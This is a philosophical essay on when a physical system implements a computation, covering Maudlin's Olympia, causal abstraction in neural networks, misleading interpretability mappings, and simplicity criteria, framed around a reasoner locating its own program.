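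Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, added that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones they were introduced to avoid. If he is right, this undermines Chalmers's argument that internal structure protects even automata without inputs. That protection would have been useful to a reasoner, because a whole world has no outside inputs.

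Such a case could arise with the three clocks and dials if a steel rod connected the dials so that they always had the same setting. The mismatched settings that caused trouble would no longer occur, and the system would move from every remaining state to the right successor. It would therefore satisfy the conditionals, unless we also count states in which the rod is broken. Chalmers says that the components must be independent "in some strong sense", which presumably excludes the rod. But then the definition relies on a prior notion of which parts could have varied separately. The theory of causal models tries to make that notion precise in terms of what would happen if someone set one variable directly.

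### One machine, several programs

Even a definition that excludes rocks can allow one machine to run several complex programs at once. Shagrir shows this with electronic gates that have three voltage bands. One is an AND gate that can be in two different states at the same time, depending on where we put the line between 0 and 1. Another gives an output in the top band if both inputs are in the top band, in the bottom band if both are in the bottom band, and in the middle band otherwise. This is an AND gate if only the top band counts as 1, but an OR gate if the middle band also counts as 1.

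We have to use the same reading throughout the machine, so a row of identical gates can't count as AND, OR, AND, OR. But Shagrir can alternate the two types of gate, so that the row performs four AND operations on one reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that we can build machines of any size this way, with two equally complex automata running on the same voltages.

One of his examples doesn't work as he describes it. The gate is supposed to compute XOR (exactly one input is 1) on the first reading and NAND (not both inputs are 1) on the second. But two 3-volt inputs produce an output in the middle band, so on the second reading both inputs and the output are 1, whereas NAND requires an output of 0. So we can't combine any two gates we like with three bands and two cut-off points. The general conclusion still holds if we use four bands, because a wire can then carry two independent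 bits. One reading counts the top two bands as 1, and the other counts the second and fourth. Chalmers's definition permits both, although the second reading groups voltages that aren't next to each other.

Chalmers is not very worried by such cases, and suggests that we ascribe a mind to a pair consisting of a system and an automaton. He gives the same answer to Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows a program by hand. The person's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another, and the two remain distinct even though the person moves the marks.

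So a reasoner that finds its program in a machine can't conclude that the machine is running only that program, or running it on only one input. If G's sensor delivers 3 volts to a chip made of Shagrir's AND gates, the same chip may run G on 0 and also run G on 1. The definition can list the inputs on which G runs, but it gives no probabilities for them. If G weights them equally, a small change in how it counts readings will change what it expects to see. G will also have trouble choosing, because its two instances may send different outputs through the same wire.

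### Limits on grouping and purpose

Philosophers have proposed other ways to strengthen the link between physics and computation. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) lists proposals that require causal connections, support for counterfactuals, dispositions or mechanisms, and proposals that restrict how we group physical states or what practical function the system serves.

In a 2001 proposal that Shagrir summarises, Matthias Scheutz starts from a physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts physical states into types. Relative to those types, a physical system has a characteristic automaton that captures its entire causal structure. The system implements another automaton only if every system with the same characteristic automaton would implement it too. A rock might then run something very complex relative to quantum mechanics but only simple automata relative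 to a theory of large objects.

Shagrir considers this an improvement on Chalmers's account, but it doesn't remove the double readings Shagrir identified. The characteristic automaton of his AND/OR gate has three values, and any system with that three-valued structure also implements both AND and OR. A reasoner faces a further difficulty because the theory in a physical hypothesis is typically about fields and particles, where Scheutz's restriction is weakest. An engineer can choose circuit theory because she knows what the device is for, but the reasoner would have to justify that choice before it had found any circuits.

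Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account uses the purpose directly: it defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to compute, and holds that what the system computes doesn't depend on the material it is made of. Piccinini decides between two readings of a gate by looking at how the mechanism interacts with its surroundings, for instance through a keyboard and a display, or through sense organs and muscles. If the middle band lights G's lamp just as the top band does, both should count as 1.

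Shagrir replies that the surroundings can have the same ambiguity. The middle band might make an arm move slowly and the top band might make it move fast. We could then count slow movement as either movement or no movement. Tying the reading to specific physical movements would settle this, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a person.

A hypothesis about the world could include facts about who built a chip and why, but the reasoner would need a way to recognise purposes in a description of particles, which seems at least as hard as recognising programs. It also isn't obvious that purpose should matter. If G's chip had formed by accident, with no purpose, it would still respond to the sensor and light the lamp, and G would presumably still receive an input.

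### Laws and single histories

Chalmers's definition can't be applied to a world's history alone. Take a world that consists only of the three-cell chip, starting in 000. Its complete history is 000, 000, 000 and so on. One world program produces this history by storing three cells and applying the rules for G at each step. Another produces it by printing 000 at every step. Only the first program has rules for what would follow 100 or 010, so only the first describes a world that runs G.

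A hypothesis therefore has to include laws that cover states the world never enters. A universal prior that predicts observations can add together all the programs with the same output, but a reasoner using this definition has to distinguish between them. The reasoner also has to know which parts of a program's memory represent the state of the world. The second program fails the test because changing a symbol it has already printed would not affect what it prints next.

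The laws must cover states in which one region is different and the others are unchanged, but physics may not permit such states. In electromagnetism, for example, changing the charge in one region without also changing the surrounding field violates Gauss's law. So if a cell stores its bit as an electric charge, the reasoner needs a rule for what else to change when it considers a different bit.

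It also needs to specify which surroundings count. If the conditionals had to hold in every state of the rest of the world, no real computer would pass, because a hammer blow can stop any chip from making the right transition. Chalmers allows for this by saying that they should hold in all "or perhaps most" situations. But a complete physical hypothesis covers an enormous number of possible surroundings, and "most" has no definite meaning without a way of weighting them.

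## Do parts of a machine that never act affect what it computes?

The working three-cell chip and the faulty one behave identically if they start in state 000, yet only the working chip implements the automaton. The circuitry responsible for this difference does nothing during the run. So if a criterion uses counterfactuals, what a machine computes during a run can depend on parts that stay idle.

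In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) designed an imaginary machine to make this consequence as extreme as possible. He wanted to know how little physical activity a machine needs to run a given program.

### A replay with backups

The construction starts with Klara, a clockwork Turing machine that runs a program π. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each either full (1) or empty (0). Suppose Klara runs π for *N* steps from a starting tape τ. We record which trough it visits at each step and what it does there, then rearrange the troughs in the order of the visits. If Klara returns to a trough, we put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always have the same content.

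A much simpler device can now replay the run. An armature moves from left to right, using a hose to fill the troughs Klara would have filled and knocking open the drains of those Klara would have emptied, regardless of what the troughs contain. Maudlin says that if the armature alone computes anything, it computes only a constant function.

He adds a float to each trough and runs a chain from each float to a separate copy of Klara. He calls the resulting machine Olympia. A block of wood between each copy's gears holds it in the state Klara would have reached at that step. If a trough has the wrong content when the armature arrives, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over while the armature stops. On τ, no float moves and no copy starts. But Olympia would also behave correctly on any other tape, so it satisfies all of π's conditionals. Chalmers's requirement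 of distinct regions doesn't seem to exclude Olympia, because the troughs are distinct regions and we can treat everything else as one control unit.

Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of every copy, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out a block, the gears would hit the metal and jam. Olympia therefore no longer runs π, although on τ it does exactly what it did before. Olympia also stops running π if the chains rust until they would snap when pulled.

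### What the argument assumes

Maudlin argues against the theory that having an experience, such as a toothache, consists in running the right program. Only some of his premises are about experience.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| A machine runs π only if it would also follow π on other tapes | Computation |
| Olympia runs π if the backups work, but not if they would jam | Computation |
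| On τ, the same physical activity takes place in both cases | Physics |
| Running π on τ is enough for a toothache | Consciousness |
| Only a system that performs a nontrivial computation can have a toothache | Consciousness |
| Systems with the same physical activity during a period have the same experiences during it | Consciousness |

The premises about computation and physics are consistent with each other. They imply only that two machines can go through the same activity while running different programs. The contradiction appears when we add the premises about consciousness, because the working Olympia then has a toothache and the jammed one does not, despite their identical activity.

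Maudlin defends the physical premise with a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though removing them changes what a different push would do. To defend the link between activity and experience, he imagines researchers who record every neural firing in a brain during two periods and find that the records match exactly. They would infer that the experiences matched too, even if someone had cut a connection between silent neurons in the meantime. Campero and colleagues report a related point about anaesthesia, which presumably works by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, but they add that not everyone shares this intuition. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure, counts inactive elements too.

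Chalmers accepts the premises about computation. In his view, such conditionals are part of computational organisation, so the piece of metal changes what Olympia computes. In 1996 he said that Maudlin's argument needed an in-depth treatment of its own, but he did not say whether the metal could also remove an experience.

A reasoner that is only looking for its own code avoids the contradiction, but the result is still strange. If it expects to receive an input only where its code runs on that input, then a piece of metal that never touches anything determines whether it might be inside Olympia.

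### Deleting one branch at a time

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a similar argument about ordinary software. A robot, R1, runs a program that we assume gives it experiences. It looks at a red square throughout and reports the colour. We know the input in advance, so we know which way the program will go at every branch. Bishop deletes the branches it won't take, one at a time, until a single unbranching sequence remains. The robot's behaviour never changes. If unused branches mattered to experience, deleting them would at some point have to make the red fade or disappear. Bishop finds this implausible, so he concludes that the final robot, R2, has the same experience as R1. Under Putnam's mapping, any open physical system goes through such an unbranching sequence of states, so a rock would then have that experience too.

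The deletions alone are not enough to get from the robot to the rock. After the last deletion, the robot still has a processor in which each state causes the next, while the rock has only a mapping that someone made to fit its history.

Chalmers objected that R1 is sensitive to its input and R2 is not. Bishop replies by imagining damage to R1's frame store, the memory that holds the camera image, so that it permanently contains a red square. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. This is a good argument that being cut off from the outside world doesn't matter. However, a different image in the frame store would still change what R1's program does, but not what R2's does.

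If we ask only about computation, nothing needs to fade. Starting from 000, the three-cell chip uses just one of its eight conditionals. If we change what would follow 110, the chip implements a slightly different automaton instead of the original. By this very strict standard, a laptop with one corrupted instruction in a branch that the program doesn't take today would not be running the program at all, though a reasoner would presumably still want to count it as running the program.

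### Must the input do something?

In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes (1991) argues that computation requires the input to be an active cause of the computing, and that Olympia fails this condition. On τ, the water in the troughs doesn't cause the armature to do anything. If Olympia computes neither with the metal nor without it, then adding the metal doesn't remove a toothache.

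This reply relies on a notion of active cause stronger than counterfactual dependence, since the armature would have stopped if a trough had held the wrong content. A strong enough notion may also disqualify ordinary computers, which often represent a 0 with a low voltage that leaves a transistor switched off. Campero and colleagues point out that an artificial neuron that doesn't fire still carries information, and it's not obvious why a float that stays still should be any different.

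Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, defines implementation in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies like that of sugar to dissolve in water. On his theory, computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material, so extra structure isn't required. This suggests that Olympia differs from a chip, because the chip's tendency to respond to a 1 belongs largely to the same transistors that are now responding to a 0, while Olympia's belongs to separate clockwork.

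Klein returned to the case in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), where he accepts that Olympia computes but groups it with Turing's O-machines, which can get answers from an outside source (an "oracle") in a single step. He identifies a machine's basic operations by the places where someone could intervene on it. On this view, a machine that reproduces a fixed series of changes has a different architecture from a Turing machine, even if it would have acted like one on another tape. A reasoner that wanted a step-by-step run of its own code could reject Olympia on these grounds.

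Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, attributes Maudlin's conclusion to a misconception about how an algorithm differs from actual computations. Along these lines, one could say that the metal changes which algorithm Olympia would follow in general, but not the computation it carries out on τ.

### Load-bearing parts

Maudlin himself suggested that if a mind requires a certain program, then the physical activity must directly support the program's counterfactuals. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop a similar idea into a formal definition. They want to know when a simulated brain has the same organisation as a real one, and they compare how the internal parts of each would respond to interventions. Their example has two internal bits, *x* and *y*, an input bit *u*, and *x* as its output:

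$$x_{t+1}=y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=x_t\oplus u_t$$

The symbol ⊕ means "1 if the two bits differ, otherwise 0". If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A device that only stores these outputs will show them even if every input is 0, although the real system would then output only 0s.

| Device | Right outputs on the recorded inputs | Right outputs on other inputs | Right response to internal changes |
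|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers, updated at each step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit with new parts for every step | Yes | Yes, up to a fixed length | No |
| Table of outputs for every input history | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stored outputs of one run | Yes | No | No |

The circuit with new parts for every step fails because no single part plays the role of *y* throughout. To hold *y* at 0 in the first device, we fix one register, but in the circuit we would have to fix a series of parts.

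Kanai and Ma also require that the parts responsible for the counterfactuals be "load-bearing", meaning that they help to produce the system's current state. The register for *y* qualifies, because the machine reads and writes it at every step. Olympia's blocked copies of Klara don't, so on this account Olympia lacks the relevant structure whether or not the copies would jam. (In their discussion, Kanai and Ma call the armature the idle component. This must be a slip, because the armature does all the work on τ.)

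### Can "intrinsic" be defined without a circle?

Kanai and Ma call a grouping of physical states intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

- Physical processes within the system support the transitions between groups.
- Admissible interventions change those transitions in a lawlike way.
- Relabelling the variables makes no difference.
- Causal role, rather than an observer's interpretation, identifies each group.
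- The current group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group.

Kanai and Ma's account of "admissible" interventions is circular. They explain that admissible interventions are those that belong to the system's own physical organisation. But we were supposed to learn that organisation from the intrinsic grouping, which we can't find without already knowing which interventions are admissible.

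One possible solution is to count every physical change to any small region as an allowed intervention. Olympia then seems to meet the condition on interventions. If we fill a trough that should be empty, the float rises, a copy of Klara starts, and the transitions that follow are exactly those of π. Kanai and Ma claim that idle parts fail both this condition and the one on relabelling, but I don't see why they would. So the load-bearing requirement seems to be an additional condition that needs its own definition.

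As an additional condition, it may be too strict for ordinary computers. Suppose G goes to line 10 on input 0 and line 20 on input 1. When the input is 0, the memory cells that hold line 20 contribute no more to the run than a blocked copy of Klara does. To count the laptop as running G, we could treat the memory as a single part, which the processor reads constantly. But then we could also treat the armature and the copies of Klara as a single part, which is also active. Whether something is idle depends on how finely we divide the machine, and Kanai and Ma leave the choice of scale open.

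A reasoner could avoid the circle by defining "intrinsic" using the variables and laws already in its physical hypothesis. This works for particles, but the reasoner still needs a rule for grouping particles into the parts of a program.

### What a recording depends on

Whether a replay has experiences is a different question from whether its behaviour depends on what the program would output. Maudlin's argument assumes that an experience is complete during the time it occurs, so only activity at that time can matter. Dependence on a program's output isn't an event like this, and it can come from something that happened long before the replay.

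Suppose the toy agent G runs on input 1 on Monday, and someone records its lamp. On Tuesday, a playback device replays the recording on a second lamp, next to a sensor that reads 0. If G's behaviour is (a, b), the recording shows b.

| Behaviour of G | Recording of G on 1 | What G would do on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | dark | dark |
| (0, 1) | lit | dark |
| (1, 0) | dark | lit |
| (1, 1) | lit | lit |

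If the recording is lit, G's behaviour is (0, 1) or (1, 1), which give different outputs on input 0. The recording therefore doesn't determine G's output on 0, so Tuesday's lamp can't count as showing what G does on the sensor's reading.

But the recording does depend on b, and this matters for G's decision. Say a lit lamp is worth 1 point on Monday and costs 3 points on Tuesday. If G receives a 1 on Monday and knows about the recording, it should output 0, because an output of 1 leads to a total of −2. G can work this out without deciding whether the player has experiences or counts as a run of G. (Whether G, on receiving a 1, should suspect that it is already Tuesday is a harder question, and the dependence alone doesn't settle it.)

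If someone had instead made the tape by tossing a coin, G would have no reason to take Tuesday into account. The two tapes and the idle machinery around them could be physically identical, differing only in how the tapes were made. So G can't tell from the replaying machine alone whether a replay depends on G's output.

When choosing an output, G needs to consider an idle part only to the extent that the part might act. Suppose the player also has a backup, a working copy of G that takes over if Tuesday's sensor reads 0, and suppose G must choose both a and b in advance. If the sensor has probability *p* of reading 0, then a controls Tuesday's lamp with probability *p*, and jamming the backup removes that control. If *p* is zero, jamming the backup doesn't change the outcome of any choice G could make, though by Chalmers's definition it can change which program the player is running.

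## Can the theory of causal models say which mappings count?

Kanai and Ma's definition depends on which interventions are admissible, and Chalmers's depends on which parts of a machine could have varied separately. A causal model makes both explicit. It consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that calculates its value from the values of certain other variables. We run the model by starting with the variables that depend on no others and working forward. We intervene on a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and running the model again. This can change the variables downstream but not those upstream.

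Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal models to define implementation. They represent the physical system as a detailed model *L* and the computation as a coarser model *H*. One map, τ, turns states of *L* into states of *H*, and another, ω, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The two maps form an exact transformation if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

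$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the detailed model after the intervention. On the left, we change some voltages in a chip, let it run, and read the result as bits. On the right, we read the voltage change as a change of bits, then run the program. In the three-cell chip, for example, raising the voltage of the setting cell while the stored reading is 0 must light the lamp, because switching from "copy" to "flip" lights it in the program.

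### A network that compares two pairs

The paper's main example is a circuit with four input bits and three XNOR gates, which output 1 exactly when their two inputs are equal. The first gate computes B<sub>1</sub> from A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, the second computes B<sub>2</sub> from A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub>, and the third computes the circuit's output C from B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>. The circuit solves hierarchical equality, a task psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees, in which the subject judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both mismatched.

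The detailed model is a small neural network with inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, two layers of four hidden units, and an output *y*. Its units use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer is

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

Let *p* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> and *q* = *h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>, which are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs. The second layer calculates ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit adds the first two and gives the others a weight of −0.99:

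$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

To map the network to the circuit, we match each *x* to the corresponding A. We set B<sub>1</sub> to 1 if *h*<sub>1</sub> = *h*<sub>2</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> to 1 if *h*<sub>3</sub> = *h*<sub>4</sub>, and C to 1 if *y* is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't map to anything in the circuit. With binary inputs, *p* and *q* can only be 0 or 1, so four cases cover all 16 inputs.

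| *p*, *q* | B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> | C in the circuit | *y* | C read from *y* | *y* if the weights were +0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.98 |

The minus signs are necessary. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1.98, which we would read as C = 0, even though both pairs are mismatched and the circuit outputs 1.

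The same four cases also cover interventions. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 1, 1), so C is 1. If we overwrite *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> with 1 and 0, the values they would have if *x*<sub>1</sub> were 1, then *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and *y* is 0.01, so C is 0. Setting B<sub>1</sub> to 0 in the circuit has the same effect. Giving a variable the value it would have had on another input is called an interchange intervention.

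The mapping τ has to leave out the state where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are both 1. No binary input produces this state, but we can force it. The two values are then equal, so we would read B<sub>1</sub> as 1, but *p* is 2 and the network behaves as if the first pair were mismatched. The definition allows us to leave this state out because τ doesn't have to cover every state.

Geiger and colleagues call the circuit a constructive abstraction of the network. In a constructive abstraction, we sort the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some out. The value of each coarse variable depends only on its own group. This is close to Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions.

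### Redrawing the variables

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of neurons for each variable in a causal model. When researchers looked for the XNOR circuit in a network trained on hierarchical equality, no grouping of its neurons matched. They found a match only after rotating a layer's activation space, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

A translation is a one-to-one recoding of a system's variables into new ones. According to Geiger and colleagues, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The translation must come from an allowed class, but they don't specify which translations that class includes.

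In a second circuit, D<sub>1</sub> compares A<sub>1</sub> with A<sub>2</sub>, as before, but D<sub>2</sub> computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. No part of this circuit compares only A<sub>3</sub> with A<sub>4</sub>, as B<sub>2</sub> did in the first. We can still recover B<sub>2</sub> by checking whether D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> match. Recoding D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> as B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> in this way is one-to-one, so if the allowed class of translations includes it, the second circuit implements the first.

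The interventions become more complicated, however. To imitate setting B<sub>1</sub> to 1, we must hold D<sub>1</sub> at 1 and replace D<sub>2</sub> with a gate that compares only A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub>. Replacing a gate rewires the circuit rather than changing a value in it. Geiger and colleagues permit such operations as long as they are modular, so that two operations on different variables have the same result in either order. They acknowledge that many people would still deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm.

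### Any network, any algorithm

If we allow every translation, the triviality problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a neural network then implements every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
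- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof takes the layers one at a time, but one layer is enough to show the idea. Suppose a box receives a sensor reading and a setting, 0 for "copy" or 1 for "flip", and looks up the correct lamp output for each of the four possible inputs in a stored table. Its only internal state is a pair of voltages, and each input produces a different pair. We want to show that the box runs an algorithm that first stores the reading separately and then combines it with the setting.

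We number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4. We recode the voltages so that input *k* gives the pair (*k*, *k*), and let the first number stand for the stored reading. Each number now encodes the whole input. If we take the first number from a run on 10 and put it into a run on 00, we get (3, 1), which never occurs normally. The algorithm would then have a reading of 1 and a setting of "copy", so it would light the lamp. We are free to decide which voltages (3, 1) stands for, so we choose a pair of voltages that the box never reaches by itself and that lights the lamp. We do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, and the box passes every test.

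Real-valued activations always provide enough hidden states for this recoding, because only countably many occur on actual inputs, while uncountably many lead to each output. The network doesn't have to grow, unlike Chalmers's machine, whose regions all copy one another, because the recoding does the copying.

The theorem requires the network to solve the task, so it covers only algorithms with the same behaviour as the network. In this respect it resembles Chalmers's result about the notebook. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the recoding. A computer stores activations with limited precision, which may be less than the proof needs.

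Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They first trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality to over 99% accuracy. They then measured how often the network, after an interchange intervention, gave the output that the algorithm would give. With rotations as the maps, the match with the XNOR algorithm became much worse in the third layer, but with a reversible neural network it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on an untrained network. An algorithm that copies the first object before working out the answer stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

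They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. Presumably the map itself computed the answer. An untrained model's hidden states still distinguish the sentences, so the map can work out the order of the names and then choose a hidden state that produces the right answer.

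### Generalisation, and a problem with linear maps

Geiger and colleagues accept this result and keep their definition, even with unrestricted translations. For every change to the algorithm, the mapping supplies an operation on the network with the corresponding effect, and they think a minimal notion of implementation should require only this. But they don't think every implementation explains what a system does. If a child passes the equality test with shapes and faces because she is using the XNOR algorithm, she should also pass it with arrows that point up or down. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect success with the new items.

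Some evidence supports this view. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps failed when the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences. However, Geiger and colleagues overstate the difficulty of finding contrived maps when they write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. The networks couldn't learn maps for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they could for the XNOR algorithm and the one for names.

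Sutter and colleagues had suggested that researchers could use only linear maps when they have reason to think that a network stores information linearly. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can mislead too. A researcher could add a neuron to an English language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The model's behaviour wouldn't change. But the same layer also contains a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into one "gender" variable, so that changing the variable also changes the verb. The model then seems to have a mechanism by which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

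An invertible linear map can provably make such a connection whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. In experiments with a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation connected gender to verb number. This is weaker than full implementation, because replacing a sentence's gender with its own value changes nothing, so the model still uses a singular verb for "the woman".

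Their arithmetic case is more worrying because the model can do the task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm would carry a one from the units to the tens. They found a "carry" variable with the same kind of map. When the model is adding 27 and 64, replacing the carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 changes the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions that the map uses leaves the accuracy at 98.8%, so the model doesn't seem to need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

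### Limits a reasoner could justify

Unlike these researchers, a reasoner looking for itself knows from its source code which algorithm to look for, but it has no neurons or training task to start from. Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between two causal models, so someone must first describe the physical object as a causal model. For the three dials joined by a steel rod, the answer depends on whether the model has a variable for each dial or one for all three, a choice the theory makes explicit but doesn't settle.

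Allowing only mappings that use the physical hypothesis's variables without recoding them would exclude both the second XNOR circuit and the box with the stored table. The reasoner could justify this rule without knowing where its program is. But the rule is too strict, because it would also have excluded the trained network whose circuit appeared only after a rotation. For the same reason, it would probably miss a reasoner that is itself a neural network.

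Limiting the maps to linear ones is well justified inside a neural network, because each layer first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. Even there, linear maps can miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. The justification from weighted sums doesn't apply to a physical hypothesis. A network on a laptop consists of voltages that encode activations in floating-point format, and this encoding isn't linear, so the reasoner would have to find the network before it could apply the limit. In quantum mechanics, the limit may exclude almost nothing. A quantum state is a vector, and every reversible computation on bits is a linear map of such vectors, so the map itself could run the whole program.

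*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter definition that allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This might block parasite features that rely on amplifying a small difference. But a vector's length depends on how the activations are scaled. We can multiply a ReLU unit's activation by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000 without changing what the network does. The corresponding map from the rescaled activations may then be allowed, even if the original map was ruled out for lengthening vectors.

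Another possible limit would require every intervention to leave the system in a state it reaches on some input. The box with the stored table would fail, because all twelve mixed pairs stand for states it never reaches. But an ordinary computer that keeps its input in memory while working on it would fail too. If A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are both still stored as 1, then setting B<sub>1</sub> to 0 creates a combination that no input produces. The limit doesn't reliably exclude parasite features either. Sutter and colleagues point out that these features can move a network into states it visits on other inputs.

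For their own test, Sutter and colleagues compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. For a real feature, such as whether the subject is plural, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles. A reasoner could make this comparison without knowing what the variables mean. But they also rely on knowing that gender and verb number are unrelated in English, and they admit it is hard to define when two directions operate independently in a network.

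The theorem and the experiments also assume that we know how to read the network's inputs and outputs. Unless a reasoner has another way to determine how to read its sensor and lamp, it will face more spurious mappings than these results cover.

Requiring a mapping to generalise to new inputs doesn't by itself rule out the map in the theorem, because that map already covers every possible input. The test only works if we build a mapping from some of the cases and check whether it extends correctly to the rest. A map that lists a separate answer for each case will usually fail this test, while one that follows a short rule is more likely to pass. A reasoner could therefore try limiting the complexity of mappings directly.

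## Can simplicity or computing cost exclude contrived mappings?

In Putnam's rock example, nearly all the information about the program is in the mapping rather than the rock. One remedy is to penalize a mapping for its length in bits or for the amount of computation needed to apply it.

### Counting the bits in a mapping

The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* on some fixed universal computer. A million zeros have a low *K* because a short loop prints them, while a million coin tosses almost always have a *K* of about a million bits. For a mapping, *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

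Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, uses this measure to choose between rival interpretations of a physical system. An interpretation *I* is a pair of functions. One maps physical states to states of an abstract machine *M*, and the other maps *M*'s inputs to interventions on the system. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, simpler ones are better, and Millhouse judges simplicity relative to the complexity of the machine. As a yes-or-no test, the condition would be

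$$K(I)<K(M)$$

*K*(*M*) is a sensible benchmark because a physical system *P* and an interpretation *I* together determine *M*. To find out what follows a given machine state, we take a physical state that maps to it, let the system run for one step, and map the result back. Let *K*(*M* | *P*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *M* when it can consult a description of *P*. Then

$$K(M\mid P)\le K(I)+c$$

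where *c* covers the instructions for this procedure. A description of a rock doesn't help anyone write a chess program, so a mapping from a rock to a chess program must be about as long as the program. If a processor already has the program in memory, the mapping can be much shorter.

In the notes to *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse explains that he treats implementation as a matter of degree, and he doesn't insist on a cut-off. He also admits that he had been somewhat vague about what *K*(*M*) is. It matters what *M* stands for, because a function can be much simpler than a particular program that computes it. A reasoner looking for its own code can at least take *M* to be the machine it gets by translating that code, instead of the function the code computes.

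### A rock, a processor and a printout

Suppose *M* takes 10,000 bits to write down, including its starting data, and has 1,000 bits of working memory. A mapping for a real processor has to specify the chip's location, the spacing of its memory cells, and the voltage that separates 0 from 1. Say this takes 2,000 bits. The same rule applies to the cells at every step, so a longer run doesn't need a longer mapping.

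Putnam's mapping lists the machine's state at each step, so it takes 1,000*n* bits for a run of *n* steps. After three steps, it is longer than the processor's mapping. After a billion steps, which a processor can do in about a second, it takes up 125 gigabytes.

However, a mapping's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest program, and Putnam's mapping has a program much shorter than the list. If there is a clock next to the rock, the program can read the step number *t* from it, run *M* for *t* steps, and return the result. If finding and reading the clock takes 1,000 bits, the whole program takes about 11,000 bits, however long the run is. The inequality still excludes the mapping, but only because the mapping contains *M*.

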